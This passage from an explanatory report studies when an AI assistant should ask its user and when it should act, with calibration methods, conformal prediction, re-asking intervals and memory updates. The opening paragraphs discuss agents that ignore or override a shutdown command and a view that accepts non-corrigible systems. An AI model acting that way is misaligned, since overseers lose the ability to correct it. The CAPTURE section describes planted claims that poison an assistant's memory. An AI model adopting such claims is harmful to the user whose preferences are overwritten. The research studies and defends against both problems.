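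Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects any rule for learning human values that people can currently write down to settle far from the truth. The dispute is therefore about whether an agent could end up with a wrong model that its user can no longer correct. If it can't, an agent that has stopped consulting her is right about what she wants, and more deference would only make it repeat her mistakes. One participant in the discussion of information gain calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible", and wouldn't mind it. But the sign errors and missing features in the work of Carey and of Milli and colleagues are ordinary mistakes that designers make without knowing it. Reserving some probability for unknown possibilities helps only if the agent can also work out what Ruth would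 say if one of them were true.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an essay on the off-switch result, shows that repeated tasks weaken deference even when the agent's model is correct. Suppose an agent has 100 rounds to play and two possible actions, worth −1 and 1 per round. It proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut down. It would earn nothing more by obeying, but could earn up to 99 by ignoring her, waiting a round and proposing the other action. The essay's remedy is to let her say "wait" as well as "shut down", so that she can reject one proposal without ending the game. Ruth's assistant likewise needs to know whether "stop" refers to this restaurant or to all bookings.

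Two other changes have the same effect. If the agent knows that the human sometimes says "shut down" by mistake, it may override her. If answering is a burden to her, the best agent will sometimes act without giving her the chance to object. The essay presents this last result as acceptable, since a household robot that asked before touching each cup would be useless. It describes a better agent as one that asks only when it is really unsure and still shuts down when told to. In the discussion below the essay, one of its contributors adds that this works only if the agent's uncertainty is calibrated. An agent convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream might hear her beg for chocolate and conclude that she is too embarrassed to admit she likes vanilla.

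## How can an agent's confidence be calibrated before it is trusted to act?

An overconfident assistant stops asking too early and then misses the answers that would correct it. Before the assistant acts on its confidence estimates, its designers can compare them with how often it was right about what users wanted, and adjust them to match.

### Where the number comes from

An assistant can get a confidence estimate from a language model in three common ways. It can ask the model to state one, such as "90% sure the user wants an aisle seat". It can read the probability the model gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), if the provider reveals it. Or it can ask the model the same question ten times and count how many answers agree.

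*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 papers, reports that stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement among samples can all be badly off. Stated confidence tends to be a high, round number, and changes with the wording of the prompt and what the user seems to want to hear. Many providers hide token probabilities, and training a model to follow instructions can make these probabilities less accurate. Samples can agree on a wrong answer. In *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), models judged whether instructions to a household robot were clear. Without a reasoning step, ten samples from Gemma 4 agreed that 199 test instructions were clear, but 38 of those weren't, though a few of the labels may be debatable.

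All three numbers also measure what the model would say, which may not match what Ruth wants. If most travellers prefer the aisle and the assistant has no notes about her, all ten samples may be "aisle", even if she always wants the window. Sampling more often doesn't help, because the assistant still has no information about her preference.

A model may act on a preference even when it can tell that the preference is doubtful. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on conversations with 250 invented users. The models replied acceptably 83.1% of the time when a preference was settled, 36.9% when it was uncertain and 47.9% when the user had revised it. But when they only had to pick a suitable reply from four, they succeeded in 82.4% of the uncertain cases and 83.5% of the revised ones. When told which strategy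 to use, they followed it 95% of the time. It may therefore be better to get a probability from the model and use a separate rule to decide whether to ask.

### Rescaling confidence on held-out cases

To rescale a model's confidence, designers need held-out cases, which have known answers and weren't used to build the assistant. For example, the assistant could record its guess and its confidence for each of 500 bookings by many users, then ask the user for the right answer every time.

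| Stated confidence | Bookings | Guesses that were right | Actual accuracy | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 94 | 94% | 94% |
| 95% | 200 | 170 | 85% | 85% |
| 85% | 100 | 74 | 74% | 74% |
| 75% | 50 | 32 | 64% | 66% |
| 65% | 50 | 28 | 56% | 59% |

The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of bookings, is 9 percentage points. Researchers call this the expected calibration error. The last column comes from temperature scaling, which divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant T:

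ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) / T

Here p is the stated confidence, p′ is the rescaled one, and T = 1.7. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94. Dividing that by 1.7 gives 1.73, which corresponds to odds of about 5.7 to 1, or a confidence of 85%. Designers choose the T that best fits the observed answers, then test it on further cases. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the logarithm, and isotonic regression fits a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls.

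If asking takes 1 minute (c = 1) and a wrong action loses 10 minutes (s = 10), the assistant should act only when its confidence is above 90%. Before rescaling, it would act on the 200 bookings where its confidence is 95%, get 30 wrong and lose 300 minutes. After rescaling, its confidence in those bookings would no longer be above 90%, so it would ask about them, which takes 200 minutes.

Rescaling doesn't change the order of the cases. If some of the 200 bookings are almost certain to be right and others have only even odds, rescaling still gives them all 85%. The held-out cases must also resemble the ones the assistant will meet. Derner cites an audit in which rescaling fitted in one domain worsened calibration in about a third of transfers to another. Lin and colleagues tested agents on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that pooling all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only in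 late steps.

*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) puts rescaled probabilities directly into the value-of-information formula. Its system predicts the right answer, what a human would say, and the right answer given what the human says. It applies Platt scaling to all three predictions, then consults the human when the expected gain from doing so exceeds c. Wilder and colleagues trained the predictors together to maximise the combined result of human and machine, rather than following the usual approach of training each for its own accuracy. The machine's training could therefore focus on the cases it would handle alone.

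In galaxy classification, joint training reduced the total loss from errors and questions by an average of 39% for the simplest models and about 9% for larger ones. In detecting cancer in tissue images, the average gains were 5% or less, and many were not statistically significant because there were only 127 images. In one analysis, 10% of the images accounted for 68% of the pathologists' errors. Joint training cut the machine's error rate on these images from 29% to zero but raised it on images where the pathologists were almost always right. Similarly, Ruth's assistant most needs to be accurate on the bookings it will make without asking.

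### Keeping every plausible action

Conformal prediction keeps a set of plausible options instead of correcting the confidence in one guess. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a program for robots given ambiguous instructions, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter from A to E, and the program records the probability the model gives each letter. This avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length.

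The program needs N earlier cases with known answers. For each, it records the probability the model gave to the right option, then sorts these probabilities from lowest to highest. If the designers accept a failure rate of ε, the threshold is the value in position (N + 1) × ε, rounded down. In a new case, the program keeps every option whose probability is at or above the threshold. The robot acts if exactly one option remains and asks otherwise.

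Suppose Ruth's assistant has 19 earlier cases and ε = 0.1. The threshold is the second-lowest value, say 0.15. If the model now gives the aisle 0.88 and the window 0.10, only the aisle meets the threshold and the assistant books it. If the model gives them 0.80 and 0.17, both meet it and the assistant asks. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the value of its right option is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 2 in 20.

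This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, but the robot then asks more often. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the program needed help in 67% of cases with PaLM 2 and 86% with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was biased toward the letters D and E.

Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 cases and set the threshold so that, with 99% confidence, the guarantee held for that particular sample. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on the lowest confidence in each sequence, so the guarantee covered the whole task. In one test, a robot arm sorted food according to a simulated person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of 50 runs, compared with 38% for a robot that never asked. It asked at 58% of steps, compared with 72% for a rival method with equally good plans, but it still asked at least once in 92% of runs. The guarantee assumes that the person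 always answers correctly. It also doesn't include c or s, so it has the same weakness as a fixed confidence threshold.

Later work extends the idea. Derner describes IntroPlan, which has the model reason about an instruction's ambiguity before scoring the options, and RCIP, which also limits how often the robot asks. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) builds the set from sampled answers, so it doesn't need lettered options, but the set can't contain a right answer that the model never produces. *Conf-Gen* (2026) provides a conformal guarantee that, with a chosen probability, a chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions before it answers. A higher probability requires more questions.

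Designers can also set the threshold from a limit on the number of questions. If the assistant may ask about 100 of the 500 bookings in the table, it should ask about the 100 with the lowest confidence, which puts the threshold between 75% and 85%. This only requires the bookings to be ranked correctly (by expected loss, if the stakes differ), so the overconfidence does no harm. Asking about the next 100 bookings would have prevented 26 wrong seats, or 260 minutes of trouble. By stopping at the first 100, the designers implicitly count each question as at least 2.6 minutes of trouble.

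### Act, ask or refuse

CATWAY, which Derner tested in November 2026, adds a third choice, because a robot should refuse some instructions. It estimates the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, then takes the action with the lowest expected loss. Derner chose these losses:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
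| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

If an instruction is 94% likely to be clear and 6% likely to be unsafe, acting has an expected loss of 0.06 × 20 = 1.2. Asking has an expected loss of 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 2 = 1.06, so the robot should ask. In general, it should act only if

P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

and refuse if 4 × P(infeasible) + 5 × P(unsafe) > 3. If the operator changes the losses, these limits move without any new calibration.

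CATWAY gets the probabilities by having the model classify the instruction ten times and then, in an eleventh answer, rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A logistic regression, fitted to 432 labelled household instructions, converts these answers into four probabilities. Derner then froze the program and tested it on 441 more household instructions, 181 for a factory arm and a delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home test by other researchers. He used small models from three families, each with and without a reasoning step. The table shows the average loss per instruction.

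| Method | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Ten votes without the ratings | 0.372 | 0.117 | 0.242 |
| Conformal sets | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Model told the losses | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Model chooses directly | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |
| Model writes the robot's plan | 0.816 | 0.364 | 0.292 |

CATWAY was significantly better than the last three methods in all 18 household comparisons, in 9 of 18 with the new robots, and in 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. It was never significantly worse. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions, even when a scripted user insisted. But it acted immediately on only 72% of the clear household instructions, compared with 92% for a model that chose directly. Outside the household, it was not significantly better than conformal sets.

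The votes alone failed because they were so often unanimous. The program needs a setting for how much doubt remains after ten votes for "clear", and for Gemma 4 without reasoning, this was about 11%, based on the household data. Split evenly among the other three conditions, that doubt was enough to make the robot ask about every instruction with ten "clear" votes. With the new robots, all 42 of these instructions were clear, so every question was unnecessary. The ratings let CATWAY distinguish between instructions that received the same unanimous vote.

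The tests used only text, with no robot carrying out a plan. Derner chose CATWAY from 120 variants using calibration data, but he had defined the variants and the selection rule after seeing test results. CATWAY calibrates judgments of whether an instruction is clear. That is easier to learn from other people's instructions than what Ruth means by "a nice restaurant".

### Why calibration for everyone can fail for Ruth

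KnowNo's guarantee is an average over cases. If a conformal set contains the right option 90% of the time overall, it could do so 94% of the time for 95% of users and only 14% of the time for the rest (0.95 × 0.94 + 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.90). A user with unusual tastes could be in that 5% permanently. More calibration data from other people would make the average more precise but wouldn't help her.

Calibrating on Ruth alone takes more data than she is likely to provide. If the assistant's guesses are right 90% of the time in the long run, its accuracy over 20 bookings will typically differ from that by about 7 percentage points. The assistant could instead start from its accuracy across all users and adjust it as Ruth's results come in. In the earlier table, guesses at 95% confidence were right 85% of the time. The assistant could count this as 20 imaginary bookings for Ruth, 17 of them right.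 If it then gets only 4 of her first 10 real bookings right, its estimate for her drops to 21/30, or 70%. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) represents each user as a probability distribution, so a model's uncertainty can vary between users.

The assistant's own log can also mislead it. If it asks only when its confidence is below 90%, it gets answers for the 200 least certain bookings in the table, where 67% of its guesses were right. It learns nothing about the other 300, where it made 36 mistakes. Even at the same stated confidence, the bookings it asks about may differ from the others, for example if it asks more readily about unusual trips.

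Random checks can correct this bias if the assistant knows how likely each check was. Suppose it asks the user about a random one in ten of the bookings it would otherwise make alone, and 3 of 20 answers show a wrong guess. Each answer represents ten bookings, so the assistant should expect about 30 wrong guesses in 200.

### Moving the threshold after each error

An agent can adjust its confidence threshold as it works instead of fixing it in advance. In online conformal prediction, the agent becomes more cautious after each error and slightly less cautious after each success. With a target error rate of 10% and a step of 0.02, an error would raise the threshold by 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, and a success would lower it by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. These changes cancel out when one action in ten is wrong. The method doesn't assume that future cases resemble past ones, but it controls only the long-run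 average error rate, so the assistant could meet its target while making no errors with newspapers and many with client dinners.

The basic method requires feedback on whether each action was right. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers an agent that sees the right answer only when its prediction set contains that answer. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) lets a robot update its threshold when an expert's answer is available on only some steps. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) also allows for gaps in the feedback.

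An assistant can safely skip missing feedback, but counting it as success is dangerous. Suppose Ruth reports half of her wrong bookings and the assistant treats silence as approval. Its threshold will settle where it observes 10% errors, when 20% of its bookings are actually wrong. If she reports only one in ten, the observed rate can't exceed 10% even if every booking is wrong, so the threshold will keep falling.

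Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, assume that the agent never learns whether its own actions were right. Over T tasks, the agent asks at random with probability T^(−1/3) on each task and otherwise acts. Each answer shows how every possible threshold would have done on that task. The agent weights these results by the inverse of the probability of asking, so if it asks on one task in ten, each answer counts ten times. It increasingly favours the thresholds that have done best. For any sequence of tasks fixed in advance, the guaranteed success rate falls short of the chosen target by an amount that shrinks like T^(−1/3). They also prove that choosing more cleverly when to ask can't improve this worst-case guarantee.

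The agent would ask roughly 15 random questions over 60 errands and roughly 460 over 10,000 tasks. With eleven possible thresholds, the theorem allows a shortfall of more than 100 percentage points for 60 errands, so it guarantees nothing, and still allows 19 points for 10,000 tasks. An assistant for one person may therefore learn more from a simple table of its past guesses.

### Choosing a threshold from 100 decisions

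Suppose the assistant has logged 100 decisions about Ruth's seats, rooms and restaurants. Each time, it wrote down its guess and confidence, then asked her anyway, and her answers were reliable. As before, c = 1 and s = 10.

| Confidence | Decisions | Wrong guesses | Minutes lost by acting | Minutes spent asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 30 | 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 90–95% | 25 | 2 | 20 | 25 |
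| 80–90% | 20 | 3 | 30 | 20 |
| 70–80% | 15 | 5 | 50 | 15 |
| Below 70% | 10 | 5 | 50 | 10 |

Asking every time takes 100 minutes, and never asking loses 160. If the assistant acts only when its confidence is at least 95%, it loses 10 minutes to mistakes and spends 70 asking, for a total of 80. The best threshold on this log is 90%, which takes 30 + 45 = 75 minutes, compared with 60 + 25 = 85 at 80%.

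A target of at most 10% errors would have led to a different choice. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant acts 75 times and is wrong 6 times, or 8%, which meets the target. But that 8% is an average over all 75 actions. When the assistant's confidence is between 80% and 90%, it is wrong 15% of the time and should ask.

One more wrong guess in the second row would make 95% a better threshold than 90%. Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimated error rate of 3/27, or 11%, for that row. This is just above the break-even rate of 10%, so the assistant should start at 95%. On this log, that takes 5 more minutes than a threshold of 90%, but it gives the assistant more answers about the row it is least sure how to handle.

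The same table works for other stakes. For a client meeting where a mistake loses 50 minutes, the assistant should act only if its chance of error is below 2%. Even the top row doesn't meet that standard, so the assistant should always ask about such meetings.

Once the assistant uses the threshold, it will no longer get routine answers for the top row, so that row will go out of date first if Ruth's preferences change.

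## Should an agent ever stop asking for good?

Suppose Ruth has just confirmed that she wants an aisle seat, so the assistant is certain about her next flight. On each flight after that, there is a small chance that she has changed her mind without saying so. The theorems in which the agent eventually stops asking assume that this chance is zero. If it isn't, her answer gradually becomes less reliable, and the assistant has to decide when to ask her again.

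### How long an answer lasts

Let h be the chance that a preference changes between one use and the next. Suppose the assistant asks before every m-th flight and Ruth never reports a wrong seat. The flight it asks about is safe, the next has a chance of about h of being wrong, the one after that 2h, and so on up to (m − 1)h. The average is h(m − 1)/2, so each flight loses her about

c/m + s × h × (m − 1)/2

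minutes. The first part shrinks as the questions become rarer and the second part grows. Their sum is lowest at

m = √(2c/(sh))

With c = 1, s = 10 and h = 0.001, this is about 14 flights. Ruth then loses about 0.14 minutes per flight, roughly half to questions and half to wrong seats. The query rate for seats settles at 7% and never falls below that.

An assistant using the single-task rule would wait much longer, asking only when its chance of error on the current flight exceeds 10%. This happens after about 105 flights (0.999^105 ≈ 0.90). With the best interval, the assistant asks again while it is still 98.6% sure. Under the single-task rule, Ruth loses 0.51 minutes per flight, nearly four times as much, because the rule counts the answer's benefit for only one flight, although the answer also protects the flights that follow.

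| Chance of change per use (h) | Flights per question | Query rate | Minutes lost per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 45 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 14 | 7% | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 4 or 5 | 20–25% | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 1 or 2 | 50–100% | 1.00 |

If h is greater than c/s, the assistant should ask every time. The earlier example, a preference that matters in every fifth task and has about a 10% chance of changing between uses, is almost at this limit.

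The assistant can safely stop asking for good near the end of the sequence. If n flights remain after an answer, one more question halfway through those flights is worth asking only if n is greater than 2√(c/(sh)), which is 20 in this example. With 60 flights left, Ruth loses about 18 minutes on average if the assistant never asks again, and about 7 if it asks three more times.

Nobody can tell the assistant what h is, but a rough estimate is enough. Because of the square root, an estimate wrong by a factor of four changes the interval only by a factor of two, which raises the loss by about a quarter. Real data suggest that h varies a lot between preferences. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traced 1,554 lasting interests through records of what people engaged with online. People kept returning to 77% of the interests, while 13% faded and 8% were new and growing. These figures can't be converted into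 a chance per use, and someone may stop reading about hotels without changing her mind about them. But they suggest that a single re-asking interval for all of Ruth's preferences would be too short for most and too long for some.

### Questions before acting, corrections afterwards

The assistant needs to ask much less if Ruth reports its mistakes. If she reports every wrong seat, each change of mind leads to only one bad flight, and she loses hs = 0.01 minutes per flight even if the assistant never asks. If she reports a share r of wrong seats, each change leads to 1/r bad flights on average, and she loses hs/r minutes per flight. At r = 0.1 that is 0.1 minutes, still less than the 0.14 she would lose with a question every 14 flights and no reports.

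At any given flight, the chance that the assistant's note is out of date is then about h/r. A question that reveals this prevents 1/r wrong seats, so it is worth about hs/r². Re-asking is therefore worthwhile only if

r < √(hs/c)

which is again 0.1 here. An assistant whose user reports more than one wrong seat in ten can stop asking about seats and rely on her corrections. This no longer holds when h exceeds c/s, because then even one bad flight per change loses more than asking every time.

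Liang and colleagues tested how questions and corrections work together. Their agent, PAHF, could ask one question per task if its notes didn't settle an ambiguous instruction. If it then did the wrong thing, the user corrected it.

The test had four phases. The agent started with no notes and practised with feedback, then did new tasks without it. Next, the researchers changed the users' preferences and let the agent practise again on the original tasks, which now had different right answers. Finally, they tested it on the new preferences without feedback. In the household tasks, 40 simulated users had 30 tasks per phase, and the researchers inverted the reasoning behind each user's preferences. For example, a man who believed in rest and wanted herbal tea when drowsy now wanted an energy drink. In the shopping tasks, 20 simulated users had 45 tasks per phase, and the researchers reshuffled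 which product features each user liked. The agent had to choose one of three products or buy nothing, and a product was acceptable only if all its features were. The table gives the success rates in the two tests without feedback.

| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
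| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

(The paper's discussion assigns the 67.9% and 70.5% to the test after the change, but its table of results places them before it.)

The 35.7% comes from the earlier example of premature autonomy, in which confidently worded notes kept the agent from asking. The researchers repeated the test with other language models and another memory program, and each time this agent fell below the one with no memory in the household tasks. With GPT-4.1 playing the users, for example, the agent's success rate fell from 57.8% to 30.4%, compared with 42.7% for the agent with no memory.

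In the shopping tasks, the same agent improved from 34.4% to 56.0%. The agents that took corrections improved even more, so this result doesn't show that an agent can cope with change by asking questions alone. All three agents had a second round of practice, which may have mattered more in shopping, where each product had several features and the agent could ask only one question per purchase.

Corrections accounted for most of the recovery. In the household tasks, adding questions to corrections made no clear difference after the change (68.8% against 68.3%), and in shopping it added about 3 points. Questions helped mainly at the start, when an agent that learned only from corrections had to make mistakes first.

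Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of mistakes. Let K be the number of times the user's preferences change, and γ the share of tasks that are ambiguous given what the agent knows. Suppose the agent asks k questions on each ambiguous task, each with a possible answers. Leaving out constants, its regret is at most

K + γ × T / a^k

On ambiguous tasks, each answer reduces the probability that the agent acts wrongly to at most 1/a of what it was, where a is the number of possible answers. On the other tasks, the agent makes one mistake after each change in the user's preferences, then receives a correction and updates its notes. With 60 tasks, half of them ambiguous, two changes and four possible answers, the bound is 9.5 mistakes if the agent asks one question per ambiguous task and about 4 if it asks two. Asking more of these questions never reduces K, the number of changes.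 If preferences keep changing at a constant rate, K and the bound both grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

They also prove that an agent without corrections can make mistakes on at least a quarter of all tasks, or 15 out of 60. In the proof, the right action switches once, at a random time. The agent is certain, so it never asks, and nothing it sees depends on when the switch happened. The proof applies only to agents that never question a note they are sure of. An assistant that asks again every 14 flights makes at most 13 mistakes after a change, even without corrections.

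The upper bound assumes that the user answers truthfully and responds to every mistake by showing the agent the right action. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their program does little to detect mistaken feedback. Their simulated users also corrected the agent's mistakes much more reliably than the people in the chat logs complained about them. Ruth's assistant may have to make corrections easier, for example by adding "aisle seat, as usual" to each confirmation, with a button to change it. If this raised the share of wrong seats she reports from 5% to 50%, her average loss without any questions would fall from 0.20 to 0.02 minutes per flight. The extra line would be worth including if she can read it in a few seconds.

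### Telling a real change from a planted one

An assistant that quickly accepts corrections may also accept false ones. Suppose Ruth has always wanted detailed itineraries, and the assistant then reads a sentence saying she now wants only a flight number. She may have changed her mind, she may want this for one trip, or she may be joking. Someone else may also have planted the sentence in a web page or shared document to influence the assistant. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) studies how an agent can distinguish these cases.

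Two simple rules are to trust the newest statement, or to trust only what arrives through the user's own messages. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit for any rule that considers only how recently something confirmed the old preference and where the new claim came from. Let δ measure how well these two clues separate real changes from planted ones when the attacker imitates real changes as closely as possible, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Against such an attacker,

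share of planted claims accepted + share of real changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

A stricter rule can only trade one kind of error for the other. In a set of 480 matched pairs, the two clues separated real changes from planted claims by an estimated 0.34, so the share of planted claims accepted and the share of real changes rejected had to add up to at least 66%. A filter that trusted only the user's own messages accepted 21% of the planted claims and rejected 46% of the real changes, a total of 67%.

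A rule that considers the whole history of the conversation can do better, because it has more evidence. So can an agent that asks, since the user's answer is also new evidence. Write e for the chance that the agent is wrong if it decides by itself, and ε for the chance that the user's answer is wrong. According to the paper's theorem, the agent should ask when

e > c/s + ε

This is the single-task rule s(r − p) > c in another form, where r is again the reliability of the answer. If c/s = 0.1 and one answer in ten is wrong, the assistant should ask when its chance of error is above 20%. If c/s + ε is smaller than the average error of the best rule that never asks, even asking every time is better than any rule that never asks.

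Hossain and colleagues estimated the loss from delaying a response by one turn at 0.094 on their usefulness scale, and the simulated user's answers were wrong 8% of the time. These add up to 0.174, which is below the estimated average error of 0.33 for the best rule based on the two clues. The researchers warn that usefulness and errors may not be on the same scale, so the comparison doesn't confirm that the condition holds. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the user's answer, and it covers only one decision. A false note about Ruth would affect every later booking that uses it, so s should include the losses on those bookings, which makes asking worthwhile at a lower chance of error.

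Their program, also called CAPTURE, has six possible responses to a new claim and estimates how likely each is to be right. It can keep the old note, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace it, set the claim aside, or ask the user. It asks when the probabilities are spread widely over these options. The researchers set the threshold so that the program would ask at most once in 12 interactions, and in the test it asked in 7.8% of them. It doesn't use a claim it has set aside, and drops the claim after 14 days if nothing confirms it. It replaces a lasting preference only after the user makes two confident statements in separate sessions, or three in one session.

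They compared it with other programs in 480 simulated conversations with 96 users.

| How the agent updates its memory | Real changes followed | Planted claims that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the newest statements | 85.7% | 51.6% |
| Replaces whatever a new claim contradicts | 81.5% | 34.8% |
| Trusts only the user's own messages | 74.1% | 20.0% |
| Standard neural network with the same training labels | 82.1% | 15.9% |
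| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% |

Most of the improvement over the simple rules came from the training labels, since a standard network with the same labels did nearly as well. Questions contributed less, though without them CAPTURE followed 3.6 percentage points fewer real changes. CAPTURE's lead in security disappeared when attackers used a copy of the program to refine their wording. They then succeeded 24.7% of the time, compared with 22.1% against the filter that trusted only the user's messages, although this difference may be due to chance.

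Hossain and colleagues also replayed the conversations of 40 people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks, and planted claims afterwards. Of these claims, 12% succeeded against CAPTURE, compared with 28% against the program that replaced whatever a new claim contradicted. But when CAPTURE asked a question during the replay, it received the label the participant had already given that preference. The result therefore doesn't show how well people would answer such questions in the middle of their work.

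### What should happen when a note gets old

CAPTURE also lowers its confidence in each note as time passes. Without new evidence, and before a learned adjustment, confidence halves in about 69 days for a lasting preference, 7 days for one tied to a particular situation, and less than a day and a half for a passing wish. *Caching for the Future* (2026) has a language model estimate how long each note will be useful. If the model isn't available, the program uses keywords instead. It keeps notes with words such as "today" for two hours, those with words such as "meeting" or "project" for 24 hours, procedures for ten days, and other facts for 45 days. A note that Ruth wants an aisle seat when she flies to a meeting would therefore last one day.

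Better categories wouldn't fully solve this. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) points out that the same type of information can be lasting for one user and temporary for another, so an agent has to infer from each user's history how long it will last. But keeping everything leads to outdated notes. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) reports staleness rates of 49% and 33% in two tests of Mem0, a memory program that doesn't give notes an expiry date based on the events they describe.

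How the assistant handles an expired note matters at least as much as when the note expires. If it deletes its note about the aisle after 14 flights, it goes back to its original confidence of 60%, even though the note is still 98.6% likely to be right. At h = 0.001, deleting the note without asking makes sense only after about 510 flights, when the chance that it is still right has fallen to 60%. Before then, the assistant should ask Ruth when the note expires and keep it until she answers.

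However, the assistant should stop using the old note as soon as there is evidence of a change. In one test in *TEPA* (2026), users' preferences reversed completely. An agent that added new notes without removing old ones succeeded only 13.8% of the time, compared with 83.7% for an agent with no memory. The old notes still matched the topic of each request, so the agent kept retrieving them. A version that checked new notes and revoked outdated ones succeeded 91% of the time over the whole test, which was no better than having no memory, probably because each session provided fresh feedback.

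### Which notes to check

If the assistant checks at random instead of at regular intervals, it loses Ruth somewhat more time. For her seats, the best random rate is to check on about one flight in ten. The table compares the options for c = 1, s = 10 and h = 0.001.

| When the assistant asks again | Wrong seats Ruth reports | Minutes lost per flight |
|---|---|---|
| When its chance of error passes 10% | None | 0.51 |
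| At random, on one flight in ten | None | 0.19 |
| Every 14 flights | None | 0.14 |
| Never | 1 in 20 | 0.20 |
| Never | 1 in 10 | 0.10 |
| Never | 1 in 2 | 0.02 |

Random questions also help to detect changes. According to *Streaming Active Deep Forest for Evolving Data Stream Classification* (2020), Žliobaitė and colleagues proposed two strategies in 2011 for programs that classify data streams. One adjusts the confidence threshold as data arrive, to stay within a budget of questions. The other also randomises the threshold, so that the program doesn't miss changes in cases where it is confident. *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming (BIG) Data* (2016) describes a version that randomly divides the cases into two groups. The program asks when it is uncertain in one group and at random in the other. It learns from both but uses only the group with random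 questions to detect changes.

Ruth's assistant should keep its random questions separate here too, for the same reason as when it measures its error rate. Wrong guesses on randomly chosen trips are better evidence that her preferences have changed, and help the assistant estimate h.

Letting a language model choose what to check can fail badly. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave six recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, six short notes about a company and let them check the original records behind two. One note warned against repeating a certain discount, but a later record had withdrawn the warning. The models checked that note in only about one run in five, and they followed the warning in 77% of the runs where it was out of date. When Nakayashiki redirected one of the two checks to that note, the number of decisions matching the current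 record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

Redirecting the check required knowing which note was out of date, and a real assistant wouldn't know that. But in a follow-up test, a one-sentence instruction to prefer checking notes that state a limit on one of the options worked just as well. Showing the models when the records had last changed made little difference. The models were checking archived records rather than asking a user, but Ruth's assistant has good reason to follow the same rule. If its notes rule out a certain hotel, it will never book that hotel, so she will never have a booking to correct.

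The assistant can check some old notes without asking Ruth. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) distinguishes facts about the world, such as a restaurant's opening hours, from matters only the user can settle, such as what she meant by "like last time". The assistant can look up the opening hours itself and ask Ruth only about her preferences.

It can also ask when Ruth does something unexpected. Suppose seven flights have passed since her last answer, so there is a 0.7% chance that she has changed her mind. After the next booking, she opens the seat map. If she does this after 5% of bookings when she is happy with her seat and 50% when she isn't, the chance that her preference has changed rises to about 6.6%. That is below the 10% that would justify a question for a single flight. But if seven flights remain before the next scheduled question, including this one, asking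 now saves her about 0.066 × 7 × 10 = 4.6 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. If she never opens the seat map, it should still ask when the 14 flights are up, because some people who change their minds accept the wrong seat without checking the map.

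## Do current language-model agents ask at the right times?

An agent that followed the re-asking rule would ask Ruth about her seat every 14 flights or so. Most tests of current agents include no such rule. The language model can ask the user a question at any step and uses its own judgement about whether to. Most of these tests cover single tasks for a user who is new to the agent. Fewer give the agent a history of the user, and very few follow the agent from one task to the next.

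### Single tasks

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) analysed 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant. Over half lacked critical information, but language models asked about it in fewer than 11% of those cases, and models with over 120 billion parameters were not clearly better than models with 8 billion. The models may well notice the problem, since *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models recognise ambiguous questions, even though 80–95% of their responses contained only an answer. Claude models were the most likely to ask. These low rates don't prove that the models should have asked, because a wrong guess in a chat may do little harm if the user can correct it in her next message.

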